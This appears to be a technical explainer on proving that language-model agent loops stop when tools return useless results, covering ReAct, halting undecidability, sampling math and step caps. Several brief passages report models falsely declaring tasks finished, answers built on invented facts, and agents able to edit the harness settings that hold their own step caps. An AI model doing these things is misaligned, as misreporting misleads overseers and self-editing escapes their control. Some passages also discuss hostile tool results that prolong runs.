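# Termination guarantees for language-model agents whose tools return nothing useful

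## The agent loop and what it means to guarantee that it stops

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model act through tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. The model writes a request, ordinary software called the *harness* runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses what to do next. This cycle is the *agent loop*, and one pass through it, normally one model call and one tool call, is a *step*. The harness also runs the loop itself and can end it whatever the model writes. The model decides after each result whether to continue, so the number of steps is not fixed in advance and the agent might never stop. Whether it will stop is hardest to settle when the tools return nothing useful, because the model then never reaches an obvious stopping point.

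### One run, step by step

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sets out the loop that most agents still follow. At step $t$ the model has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the list of everything it has observed and done so far, and it draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct adds free text to the possible actions. Such an action, called a *thought*, only lengthens the context for the next step. It changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation.

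For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the model three other actions for use with Wikipedia. *Search* returns the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if no such page exists. *Lookup* returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string. *Finish* submits an answer and ends the run.

Suppose a user asks in what year the architect of the Sydney Opera House received the Pritzker Prize. The architect was Jørn Utzon, and he won in 2003, but the search index has broken and every query returns a paragraph about something else. The model writes a thought saying it must first find the architect, then searches for the building. The harness runs the search and appends the result, which is five fluent sentences about a lighthouse in Norway. In its next thought, the model notes that the text does not mention the opera house, and it rewords the query. This time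 the result describes a species of freshwater snail. The model then searches for "Jørn Utzon", a name it may well have learned in training, and gets a football club's 1974 season. Nothing in the loop as described forces the run to end here, or at step 30. It ends if the model produces the finish action or if the harness cuts it off.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, set up almost exactly this situation in an experiment. They took questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each need facts from two Wikipedia articles, and gave each question a knowledge base of ten paragraphs. When the source "fails", the agent receives a paragraph from another question's knowledge base. The tool raises no error, and the text reads normally.

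Many newer harnesses have dropped the finish action. In coding agents, and in the robot-control system of *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a model response without a tool call ends the task, and its text serves as the final report. A model can therefore end a run before the task is finished by accidentally omitting a tool call. A ReAct model has to produce a specific action to stop, so a garbled reply leaves the run open unless the harness treats it as an error.

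### Four kinds of unhelpful result

A tool result can be unhelpful in several ways, which affect the agent differently. The search for the opera house could return an empty list, an error message such as a timeout, a result about the lighthouse, or a corrupted page stating that Utzon won the prize in 1998.

The empty list, the timeout and the lighthouse are *uninformative*, meaning they should leave a sound reasoner's belief about the answer unchanged. Formally, $P(H \mid c, r) = P(H \mid c)$ for every candidate answer $H$, where $c$ is the context and $r$ the new result. This holds when the result was equally likely whatever the true answer is. The corrupted page is *misleading* because it moves belief in the wrong direction. A misleading result may well make the agent stop sooner, with a wrong answer backed by a citation, so a proof about uninformative results does not carry over to misleading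 ones.

An empty result is uninformative only if the tool would have returned it whatever the correct answer was. If a working index covers every Pritzker laureate and a name is missing from it, the agent learns that the person never won. A failed search can also suggest what to search for next. In one of the runs that Yao and colleagues print, a query for "goddess frigg" found no page but returned a list of similar titles, the first of which was "Frigg".

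A tool can also return text that is on topic but doesn't help answer the question. In a harder version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues returned the right pages with every supporting fact removed. A page about the Pritzker Prize that never mentions Utzon or 2003 is no more useful than the text about the lighthouse, but it is harder to dismiss.

A result may provide a lot of information about the tool even if it provides none about the answer. After the results about the lighthouse, the snail and the football club, a sound reasoner would not change its belief about the year, but would be much more confident that the index has broken. To stop because of what it has seen, the agent has to act on its belief that the index has broken.

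### An early record of the problem

Repetition and useless searches were already leading causes of failure in the original ReAct experiments. Yao and colleagues ran ReAct on PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, and sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs on HotpotQA. They sampled the same numbers for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in text without tools, and labelled all 200 runs by hand. The incorrect runs broke down as follows.

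| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including failure to escape repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search came back empty or without useful information | 23% | not applicable |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, but not matching the answer key exactly | 29% | 28% |

The top two rows account for all of ReAct's failures except those in the last row, which reflect the scoring more than the agent. In this sample, tools eliminated made-up facts as a cause of failure but introduced new ways of getting stuck.

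ReAct's percentages are best read as approximate because they do not correspond to whole runs out of 50. Yao and colleagues also describe the repetition of earlier thoughts and actions as a frequent pattern specific to ReAct, but they do not count it separately, so its share of the 47% is unknown. They suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. This is plausible because once the context makes another repetition the most likely continuation, greedy decoding has no randomness that could break the pattern.

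The paper's appendix includes an example of getting stuck. In a text game set in a simulated house, a variant of the agent that wrote no thoughts had to clean a knife. It issued the cleaning command before walking to the sink, and the game returned "Nothing happens," which indicated that the command had failed but not why. The agent then repeated the same six commands, walking between three countertops and getting the same reply, until the transcript ends.

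Yao and colleagues capped runs at seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, a fact-checking task, so a run ended even if the model did not stop on its own. They chose these limits because they found that more steps did not improve the results. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% took seven steps on HotpotQA and 1.33% took five on FEVER. In one variant, a run that hit the limit fell back on the majority answer among 21 chain-of-thought samples, which raised the share of exactly correct HotpotQA answers from 27.4% to 35.1%. PaLM-540B, the model they used, is long obsolete, but the problem persists. Most of the seven agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 kept querying a source after judging its results useless.

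### Grades of guarantee

Write $T$ for the *stopping time*, the number of steps before the run ends. If the model samples its words at random, or the tools behave randomly, $T$ is a random quantity, and "it stops" can mean several things. From strongest to weakest:

| Guarantee | Statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sure bound | $T \le N$ on every possible run, for some fixed $N$ | A harness that ends every run after 20 steps |
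| Exponentially shrinking chance of long runs | $P(T > n) \le C r^n$ for some constants $C$ and $r < 1$ | Tossing a fair coin until it lands heads, where $P(T > n) = 2^{-n}$ |
| Finite average | $E[T] < \infty$ | A process with $P(T > n) = 1/(n+1)^2$, which averages about 1.6 steps |
| Almost-sure termination | $P(T < \infty) = 1$ | A walker who moves one unit left or right with equal chance until reaching home |
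| None | No statement about $T$ | A loop that repeats for as long as the model asks for a tool |

Each grade implies the ones below it but not the ones above. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, use the coin to explain why probability one is weaker than certainty. An endless sequence of tails is possible but has probability zero. Their example of a process that ends with probability one but has an infinite average running time is the random walk. About 0.8% of walkers who start one unit from home still haven't reached it after 10,000 steps, and very long walks are common enough that the average never converges.

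The gap between the second grade and the third matters to anyone who pays for the calls. In *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs*, Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues (2015) treat as a separate problem how to find a bound beyond which the chance of still running falls exponentially. For the process in the table that averages 1.6 steps, roughly one run in a million lasts more than 1,000 steps, so a service handling a million requests a day would have about one such run daily. With the coin, the chance of passing 1,000 steps is $2^{-1000}$, too small for any service to encounter such a run.

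Sure bounds are the easiest to prove. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) gives a typical proof for a loop in which one model drafts and another criticises. A counter goes up by one each round, and an unconditional check halts the loop when the counter reaches its maximum. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), which presents a formal language for composing agents, proves a similar result for ReAct: with a limit of $n$ steps, the agent ends within $n$ iterations, whether or not the model ever signals that it is finished. That proof assumes that every model call and tool call returns. If a search request hangs forever, the agent stays within its step limit but never gives the user an answer.

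The bottom row describes real software. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 agent code repositories and confirmed 68 loops without an effective bound, spread over 47 projects. In one, a wrapper keeps calling a model as long as the model's output reports a web-search call, and adds every exchange to the context. The loop may well exit, but that depends only on the model's output, so the code alone supports no claim about $T$.

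### Who can lengthen the run

A statement about probability needs a source of randomness, which in an agent run is usually the model's sampling. The same context can lead to the finish action on one run and to another search on the next. Tool results also vary, and a proof can assume either an indifferent or a hostile environment. An *indifferent* environment returns results by a rule that ignores what would prolong the run. The broken index is of this type, since it would return the lighthouse to anyone. A *hostile* environment uses the transcript so far to select whichever result keeps the agent running longest.

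In the standard vocabulary of randomised programs, some choices have known odds and others have unknown odds. A proof has to hold however the second kind falls. Chatterjee and colleagues call these choices *demonic* when an adversary makes them and *angelic* when a friendly party does. Demonic choice is useful even when nobody is attacking because, as they point out, analysts often leave variables out of a model to keep it manageable and then assume the worst about them. A developer who does not know why a search tool fails is in much the same position, and a proof that holds against a hostile tool will hold whatever the cause of the failure.

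When an opponent makes some of the choices, the average number of steps can be finite for every plan the opponent might follow, even though no single bound covers all plans. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana illustrate this with a game in which the opponent may gamble as often as it likes. Each gamble ends the game with probability one half and otherwise quadruples the opponent's capacity to create further work. An opponent who gambles $n$ times and then plays on leaves around $4^n$ further steps with probability around $2^{-n}$, which contributes about $2^n$ steps to the average. The opponent can choose any $n$, so this average can be made as large as the opponent likes. An operator who has to set a budget for agents sent to unknown websites needs a bound that covers all plans.

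A sure bound enforced by a counter holds against any adversary. The theorem in *Semantic Early-Stopping*, for example, explicitly allows an adversary to write the drafts. But a coin-toss guarantee holds in a hostile environment only if the environment cannot lower the model's chance of stopping. Tool results go straight into the model's context, and that chance depends on the context.

### Stopping and being right

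An agent that always replies "I don't know" at step 1 is guaranteed to stop, but it is useless. If an agent may finish only when a retrieved page supports its answer, it never gives an unsupported answer. With the broken index, however, it runs forever because the index never returns a page about Utzon. When every result is uninformative, a designer cannot both require evidence before the agent finishes and guarantee that it stops. The designer has to let the agent stop without an answer or answer from memory.

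For this reason the two properties need separate proofs. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove both for a harness in which the model works and an independent check, which the model cannot alter, decides whether the work is done. One theorem bounds the number of attempts, and another shows that no task counts as done without a recorded verdict from the check. They note that the second theorem establishes only that a verdict exists, not that it is correct. In their collection of agent tasks they found 47 checks that passed when the thing to be checked was missing, all in code that had shipped and passed review. One of these, meant to catch invented legal citations, examined only citations resembling those in its reference list, so it missed a made-up case from an unknown series of law reports. After repairs, the checks wrongly accepted none of 209 deliberately spoiled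 pieces of work. When Bhardwaj and colleagues spoiled the work in new ways, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of it.

Most agents have no such check. In a plain ReAct loop, the same model picks the actions and judges whether the results suffice, and the program that called the agent gets back either a plausible answer or nothing. *VReAct* (2026), which proposes adding outside verification to the loop, treats this as the central defect because the calling program cannot tell which it has received.

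A correct answer can hide the fact that an agent's tools returned nothing useful. In one ReAct run, the model had to say which board game came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. The first search returned a district of Venice and the second returned nothing. The model then wrote that *About Time* was a 2013 film, concluded that *San Marco* was older, and finished. The answer matched the key, but Yao and colleagues labelled it a false positive, one of the 6% of ReAct's correct answers that relied on invented facts or reasoning.

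## What can be proved when the model itself decides when to stop

In most agent software, the model produces the signal that ends the run. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines 17 widely used agent frameworks and records what each one uses to decide whether to continue. Thirteen use something the model generates, and three compute the decision in framework code. The paper leaves CrewAI unclassified because CrewAI's documentation gives a maximum number of iterations but no rule for normal completion.

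| What ends a normal run | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| A call to a special finishing tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT |
| A fixed phrase in the model's text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A model signal of undocumented form | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| Framework code | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
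| Undocumented | CrewAI |

Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover the field, not at random, so 13 out of 17 is not an estimate for agent software in general. Still, a developer who picks a popular framework will probably get a loop that ends when the model decides to stop, perhaps with a step cap as a backup.

They also read the source code of five systems that ship in products, and all five check whether the model made a tool call. In Pipecat, a voice-agent framework and one of the five, an empty tool result does not trigger another model call. A search index that returned nothing would therefore stop the loop, but the broken index from the Sydney Opera House example would keep it running because it returns paragraphs about lighthouses.

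### How accurate the signal is

To find out whether models know how far along they are, Wang and colleagues added one instruction to τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. Every message to the customer had to end with a tag naming the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or finished. They worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment. Of the eleven models that did all the telephone-support tasks, four mostly left the tag out. The other seven included it at least 93% of the time, but it was often wrong. Four successive OpenAI models, in order of release, gave the correct stage this often:

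| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The figures for the last two models ignore a formatting wrapper that the strict scoring rejected. The older models lost track mid-task, usually naming a stage they had already left. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes mid-task, but it reported unfinished work on about half of the finished tasks. If a harness acted on that tag, this error would make runs longer.

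The tag was an extra requirement and did not end the run. In a variant of the benchmark without a customer, the model ends the run by calling a function named "done". Of 114 tasks, 63 ended this way with a score of zero for GPT-4.1, and 30 for GPT-5.5. Some of these may be other kinds of failure, but in one run the model declared the task done when the customer's connection measured 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200.

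A model's stop signal can be inaccurate and still be certain to arrive eventually. It is certain only if it arrives in every possible run, and no program can determine this for every agent.

### Why no program can check every agent

A *Turing machine* is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed, finite table of rules. It can carry out any algorithm. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine and input, whether the machine eventually halts. Deciding this is called the *halting problem*, and problems that no algorithm can solve in all cases are called *undecidable*.

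The proof also applies to agents that can run arbitrary programs. Suppose a program $V$ could take any agent's full description and correctly report whether the agent will stop. A developer could then write an agent that runs $V$ on its own description, searches forever if $V$ reports that it will stop, and stops at once if $V$ reports that it will run forever. Either way $V$ is wrong, so no such program exists. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to a program meant to verify that an AI system's outputs are always acceptable.

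Can an agent run arbitrary programs? Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, construct one that can. Their agent consists of two transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models), a memory and a few simple tools. It works as follows:

1. The memory starts out holding the input.
2. The decision transformer reads the memory, and a tool checks its output for a stop signal.
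3. If there is no stop signal, the execution transformer works out the next change, a tool writes it into the memory, and the agent returns to step 2.

To imitate a particular Turing machine, Qiao and colleagues set the weights of the two transformers so that each pass through the loop carries out one step of the machine. The decision transformer signals a stop when the machine reaches its halting state. If the machine halts after $t$ steps, the agent runs its decision transformer at most $t+1$ times. The tools are the same for every machine, and each runs in time at most proportional to the length of its input. A single transformer with finite precision cannot do the same for inputs of every length. It fails even at arithmetic, because its encoding of word positions starts to repeat and very small attention weights round to zero.

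The formal definition of imitation covers only inputs on which the machine halts. Proving undecidability also requires the agent to run forever whenever the machine does. The construction ensures this because only the halting state produces the stop signal.

*Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) obtains a similar result for one language model with an external memory that stores the machine's tape in numbered blocks. The paper states the result for a memory that grows with the length of the input. For undecidability, the memory must also be free to grow during the run. If its size has a computable limit for each input, it has finitely many states, and one can check them to decide whether the run stops.

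Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK* that it is impossible to quantify an agent's risk before it runs. They imagine an agent instructed to simulate a given Turing machine and to delete the computer's root directory if and only if the machine halts. A program that could always tell in advance whether such an agent will delete the directory would solve the halting problem. Their conclusion goes further than this proof, which rules out a single checker that is right about every agent but doesn't settle what can be established about a particular agent.

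The constructions also depend on weights chosen for the purpose, and trained models follow long procedures less faithfully. Qiao and colleagues gave GLM-4.5-Air 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. It got 83.4% right when it worked through them one operation at a time in an agent loop, compared with 72.9% in a single reply. A model with that error rate would soon make a mistake when simulating a long computation. So undecidability concerns the class of all possible agents and does not predict that any deployed agent will run forever.

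### A model that halts, in a loop that may not

Melo and colleagues describe how a system may not be guaranteed to halt even though its main component always does. One pass through a neural network is a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes. To write a reply, software repeats this pass until the model produces a token (a word or piece of a word) that marks the end of the text. That token might never come, so the software also cuts the reply off at a maximum length, which guarantees that each model call halts. But an agent calls the model in a loop, and limiting the length of each reply does not limit the number of replies.

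The outer loop can override the model's stop signal. Melo and colleagues discuss a technique for making models reason longer, in which the software suppresses the token that ends the reasoning and adds the word "Wait". A model could get stuck responding to each "Wait" with the same token. A proof that the model eventually gives a stop signal therefore guarantees termination only if the outer loop obeys the signal.

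One recommendation is to design systems so that halting is guaranteed from the start. The loop can have a counter, or the model can contain a parameter that forces its output to a final value after a finite number of passes. The system must then stay in that final state, whatever input arrives.

### Finite memory and particular agents

Real computers have finite memory, so whether an agent will halt is decidable in principle. A deterministic system with $M$ bits of memory has $2^M$ possible states, so within $2^M$ steps it must either halt or repeat a state, and if it repeats a state it will cycle forever. For an agent, the state has to include everything that affects its future: the context, any stored files and the internal state of its tools.

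A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens has $10^{500{,}000}$ different full contexts, far too many to check exhaustively. Melo and colleagues accept the objection about finite memory but reply that checking one computer this way requires a much larger computer. They suggest building systems that can be checked in around $2^{80}$ steps, rather than the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ that a single megabit of memory could require.

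The argument can settle a case quickly when the state is small. Suppose a harness keeps only the user's question and the latest tool result, the model always picks its most probable action, and the broken index returns the same lighthouse paragraph every time. If the model responds to the first lighthouse paragraph with another search, its next context will be identical, so it will search again. Two steps are enough to prove that the run never ends. In an ordinary agent loop, this proof doesn't work because the context keeps growing and never repeats exactly.

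Termination can still be proved for some individual agents, even though the general problem is undecidable. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) explains that a proof of termination has to rule out every infinite execution, which no collection of completed test runs can do. Some verification tools attempt such proofs for ordinary programs. For some agents, the proof is easy. If a harness holds a list of five databases and deletes each one from the list after querying it, the agent can make at most five queries, whatever the model writes. Melo and colleagues note that developers can build infinitely many provably halting systems by starting with components that halt and combining them only in ways that preserve halting.

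### One bound for every sequence of results

Suppose a deterministic agent uses a tool that can return only finitely many different results, and the agent stops on every sequence of results the tool could return. Then there is a single number $N$ such that no run takes more than $N$ steps. This follows from *König's lemma*, a theorem about infinite trees. Any tool has only finitely many possible results if the harness cuts its output to a fixed length, since a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of that length.

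The possible runs form a tree. Each node is a finite sequence of results after which the agent is still running, and the root is the empty sequence. If the tool has $b$ possible results, at most $b$ branches leave each node. If no bound $N$ existed, the tree would have nodes at every depth, and therefore infinitely many nodes. Since at most $b$ branches leave the root, at least one of them would lead to infinitely many nodes. The same reasoning applies to the next node along that branch and to every node after it, so the tree would contain an endless path. The agent would never stop on that sequence of results, which contradicts the assumption that it always stops.

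The lemma also implies that if a deterministic agent has no uniform bound, some endless sequence of results keeps it running. If every possible result is useless (an empty list, a timeout, the lighthouse paragraph), that sequence contains only useless results.

Mathematicians call this a *compactness* argument. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of it to show that probabilities over infinite texts are well defined. Its version takes, for each $n$, the set of endless sequences on which the agent is still running after $n$ steps. These sets shrink as $n$ grows. If none is empty, compactness guarantees that some sequence belongs to all of them.

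Both assumptions matter. If a tool can return infinitely many different results, an agent that always stops may still have no upper bound on its number of steps. For example, it could ask a database how many pages match its query and then read all $k$ of them, where $k$ can be arbitrarily large.

The second assumption, that the agent stops on *every* sequence, is easier to violate without noticing. Suppose a developer is sure that a failed index will eventually recover and has the agent retry until it does. The agent then stops on every sequence the developer considers possible, but its number of steps has no bound, since recovery could take any number of steps. The lemma implies that there is an endless sequence, which here is the one the developer ruled out, where the index never recovers.

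The lemma also gives a way to find $N$, which is to try all sequences of one result, then all sequences of two, and so on until the agent has stopped on every one. This search finds the bound if one exists and otherwise never ends. It can also take a lot of computation, since with three possible results and a bound of 20 there could be about 3.5 billion sequences to try.

An endless sequence may exist even if no real tool ever produces it. A tool that isn't designed to keep the agent running, such as the broken index, would produce it only by coincidence. But the operator of a hostile website who knew how a deterministic agent worked could write out the whole sequence in advance.

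### Agents that stop by chance

Most agents sample their words at random, so a different calculation applies. Let $h_t$ be the *stopping chance* at step $t$, meaning the probability that the agent stops at that step if it is still running. When $h_t$ depends only on $t$, the chance of running for more than $n$ steps is

$$P(T > n) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

Suppose the stopping chance is at least $\varepsilon$ at every step, whatever has happened before. Then at each step at most a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the surviving runs continue, so $P(T>n) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n$. The average number of steps is the sum of the chances of lasting more than 0 steps, more than 1 step, more than 2 steps and so on:

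$$E[T] = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} P(T>n) \le 1 + (1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the model has at least a 5% chance of stopping at each step, a run takes 20 steps or fewer on average. At most 0.6% of runs last more than 100 steps, and fewer than one in a million last more than 270. These figures hold even in a hostile environment, provided no tool result can push the chance below 5%.

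If the stopping chance falls over time, everything depends on how fast. Take $h_t = 1/(t+1)$, so that the agent stops with chance 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third. The chance of continuing at step $t$ is $t/(t+1)$, and in the product each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

$$P(T>n) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

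Suppose the probability that a run continues past step $n$ is $1/(n+1)$. This probability shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the run ends with probability one. Half of all runs end at the first step, but the average length is infinite because it equals the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 + \cdots$, which grows without limit. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the average is only about 7.5 steps.

Now let the chance fall faster, with $h_t = 1/(t+1)^2$. The chance of continuing is

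$$1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2} = \frac{t(t+2)}{(t+1)^2} = \frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{t+1}.$$

The first factors multiply to $1/(n+1)$, as before. The second factors are $\frac32\cdot\frac43\cdots\frac{n+2}{n+1}$, which cancel to $(n+2)/2$. So

$$P(T>n) = \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)},$$

which approaches one half. Half the runs never end, although the agent had some chance of stopping at every step. Nearly all the runs that do end finish early. After 10 steps about 45% have stopped, and a run that is still going then has only a 1 in 12 chance of ever stopping. (In the earlier process that averaged 1.6 steps, $1/(n+1)^2$ was the chance of still running after $n$ steps, not the chance of stopping.)

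| Stopping chance at step $t$ | Chance of lasting more than $n$ steps | Chance of ever stopping | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/20$ | $0.95^n$ | 1 | 20 |
| $2/(t+2)$ | $2/((n+1)(n+2))$ | 1 | 2 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | $1/(n+1)$ | 1 | infinite |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | $(n+2)/(2(n+1))$ | 1/2 | infinite |

The second and third rows show how sensitive the average is to the chance of stopping late in a run. One chance is about double the other, and the average is 2 steps with the higher chance but infinite with the lower. An operator would struggle to use test runs to tell the two cases apart, because the difference lies in long runs, which are rare.

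Du and colleagues give the general rule that, if no single stopping chance equals one, the run ends with probability one exactly when the stopping chances add up to infinity. Since $1-x \le e^{-x}$, the probability that the run is still going after $n$ steps is at most $e^{-(h_1+\cdots+h_n)}$, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then from some step on the remaining chances add up to less than one half, so a run that reaches that step has at least an even chance of never ending.

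For an agent, $h_t$ also depends on what the tools have returned. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a textbook treatment, shows that a run still ends with probability 1 if the stopping chance at each step has a lower bound that depends only on the length of the history, not its content, and these bounds sum to infinity. This holds even when the tools are hostile. The exact rule instead uses the average stopping chance among runs that are still going. That average depends on what the tools return, so a proof of termination in one environment does not establish termination in another.

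By this rule, a positive chance of stopping at every step is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to stop with probability one. An agent with a 0.1 chance of stopping at each even step and no chance at odd steps still stops with probability one. Du and colleagues construct a small neural network whose chance of stopping at step $t$ is $1/(e^t+1)$, counting from $t=0$. This chance is always positive, but about 30% of the network's outputs never end.

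### What a softmax guarantees

Language models turn their scores for possible next tokens into probabilities with a function called the *softmax*. If token $v$ has score $s_v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_w e^{s_w}}.$$

A softmax gives every token a positive probability because an exponential is never zero. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that every finite text is therefore possible in every context. At each step, an agent that samples from the full distribution has some chance of stopping and some chance of making another tool call, so no bound on the length of a run is certain unless the harness enforces one.

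Many systems choose only among the most probable tokens instead of sampling from the full distribution, which can reduce the stopping chance to exactly zero. In an example from Du and colleagues, recast here as an agent's choice of actions, the agent searches again with probability 0.7, tries another tool with probability 0.2 and finishes with probability 0.1. After trying the other tool, it uses that tool again with probability 0.9 and finishes with probability 0.1. With full sampling, the chance of stopping is 0.1 at every step, and a run averages 10 steps. With greedy decoding, the agent always searches and never stops. If it samples from only the two most probable actions, it cannot stop while it is searching, but it eventually tries the other tool and can then stop, because finishing is one of the only two options left.

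Welleck and colleagues prove that output can run forever under any decoding method that excludes even the least probable token. They construct a network that ends its text with probability one when sampling from all tokens but always ranks the end token last, so a method that excludes the lowest-ranked token never selects it. One of their remedies is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. If an agent's finish action takes several tokens to write, each of them would also need to be kept among the candidates.

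With full sampling, if the context has a maximum length, the stopping chance can't fall below some positive floor $\varepsilon$ as useless results fill the context. There are only finitely many possible contexts, each with a positive stopping chance, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest of these chances. Du and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers has such a floor even for texts of unlimited length. Attention computes weighted averages, which can't leave the range of the values that go into them, so the scores stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes. Their theorem concerns a model writing text alone, but because the floor holds for every context, it also applies to contexts that contain tool results.

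In theory, a fully sampled transformer agent meets the $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ bound in any environment, as long as the harness ends the run when the agent signals a stop. But $\varepsilon$, the floor on the probability of stopping at each step, can be too low for the bound to be useful. If the end token scores 30 points below the best alternative, its probability is less than $10^{-13}$. A floor at that level guarantees only that the average run lasts at most about $10^{13}$ steps, which is over 300,000 years at one step per second. If the finish action takes several tokens, the floor is the product of several such probabilities. Computer arithmetic can remove the floor altogether, since at single precision the probability rounds to zero when the gap exceeds about 104 points.

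Nothing in the softmax or the architecture keeps the stopping chance well above this floor while useless results accumulate. An instruction in the prompt, such as "give up after three useless results", might seem to do so. But Qiao and colleagues prove that the influence of any fixed passage on a transformer's next output fades to nothing as the context grows. For a model with $L$ layers and a context of $n$ tokens, changing $K$ earlier tokens changes the output by at most

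$$K\,C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the model. This is a statement about the limit and nothing more. With 60 layers and 100,000 tokens, the fraction is more than $10^{57}$, so the bound does not rule out a strong influence at realistic lengths. It also applies equally to an instruction to keep searching.

The context can change the signal even when the task makes no progress. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues left a task half finished, took away a tool the model needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Because they made both changes at once, the separate effects are unknown. The new context made models more likely to stop here, but no theorem guarantees that direction, and a page of useless search results could just as well make them more likely to continue.

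## Step caps and budgets, and whether they cover the loop

No theorem guarantees that a model's chance of stopping stays high enough to be useful as useless results accumulate, so a developer who wants a definite limit has to put it in the harness. The usual choice is a *step cap*, a maximum number of steps after which the harness ends the run. Proving that a step cap works takes a few lines, but making sure that real software meets the proof's assumptions is harder.

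### The counter proof

The harness keeps a fixed cap $N$ and a step count $k$, which starts at 0. Before each step, it ends the run if $k = N$. Otherwise it adds one to $k$ and lets the model take a step. The number of steps left, $R = N - k$, starts at $N$, falls by one at every step and never goes below zero, so the run takes $T \le N$ steps.

This argument doesn't depend on what the model writes or what the tools return, so the bound holds on every run, even in a hostile environment. The bound requires only that neither the model nor a tool can change $k$ or $N$, or skip the check. A coding agent fails this condition if it can edit the harness settings that include the cap.

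$R$ is the simplest example of a *ranking function*, the standard device for proving that ordinary programs terminate. A ranking function assigns a non-negative whole number to every state of a program, and each step must lower it by at least one:

$$R(s') \le R(s) - 1 \quad \text{whenever a step leads from } s \text{ to } s'.$$

From state $s$, the program can then take at most $R(s)$ more steps. For the harness that deletes each of five databases from its list after querying it, the number of databases left is a ranking function. The values have to be whole numbers, because a quantity that goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 falls at every step and never runs out. (A quantity that falls only on average supports weaker guarantees, which a later section covers.)

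Every agent with a guaranteed limit on its number of steps has a ranking function: the largest number of steps it could still take from its current state. That number is usually very hard to calculate from the agent's code. Adding a counter to the harness provides a ranking function without that calculation.

### What a single step can contain

A step cap limits the number of steps but not how long each one takes, so a single call that hangs can still stall the run. Each model call therefore needs a maximum output length, and every network call, including the model call, needs a timeout. With at most 60 seconds per model call and 30 per tool call, 20 steps with one call of each kind take at most 30 minutes.

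OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework for building agents, has offered optional timeouts on tools since version 0.9.0 of its Python edition. By default, a tool that times out returns an error to the model and the run continues. If the search index from the Sydney Opera House example timed out on every query, the agent would use a step on each attempt until it reached its cap.

A step can also contain many tool calls, because a model may request several in one reply. The cap in OpenAI's SDK counts *turns*, each defined as one model call plus any tool calls that result from it. TanStack, whose toolkit has a similar cap called *maxIterations*, warns in its documentation that one turn can produce many parallel tool calls and recommends a separate budget for them. If a model sends ten searches per turn, a cap of 20 turns allows 200 searches.

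### How caps multiply

Suppose an agent has a cap of 20 and uses each step to start a sub-agent, which has its own cap of 20. The software that contacts the model tries each failed call up to three times. The sub-agents can then make

$$20 \times 20 \times 3 = 1{,}200$$

model calls, and the outer agent can add 60 of its own. No counter ever exceeds 20. The bound is still sure, but it is 60 times what an operator who typed "20" probably had in mind. A third layer of agents with the same cap would raise it to 24,000, before counting the calls made by the layers above.

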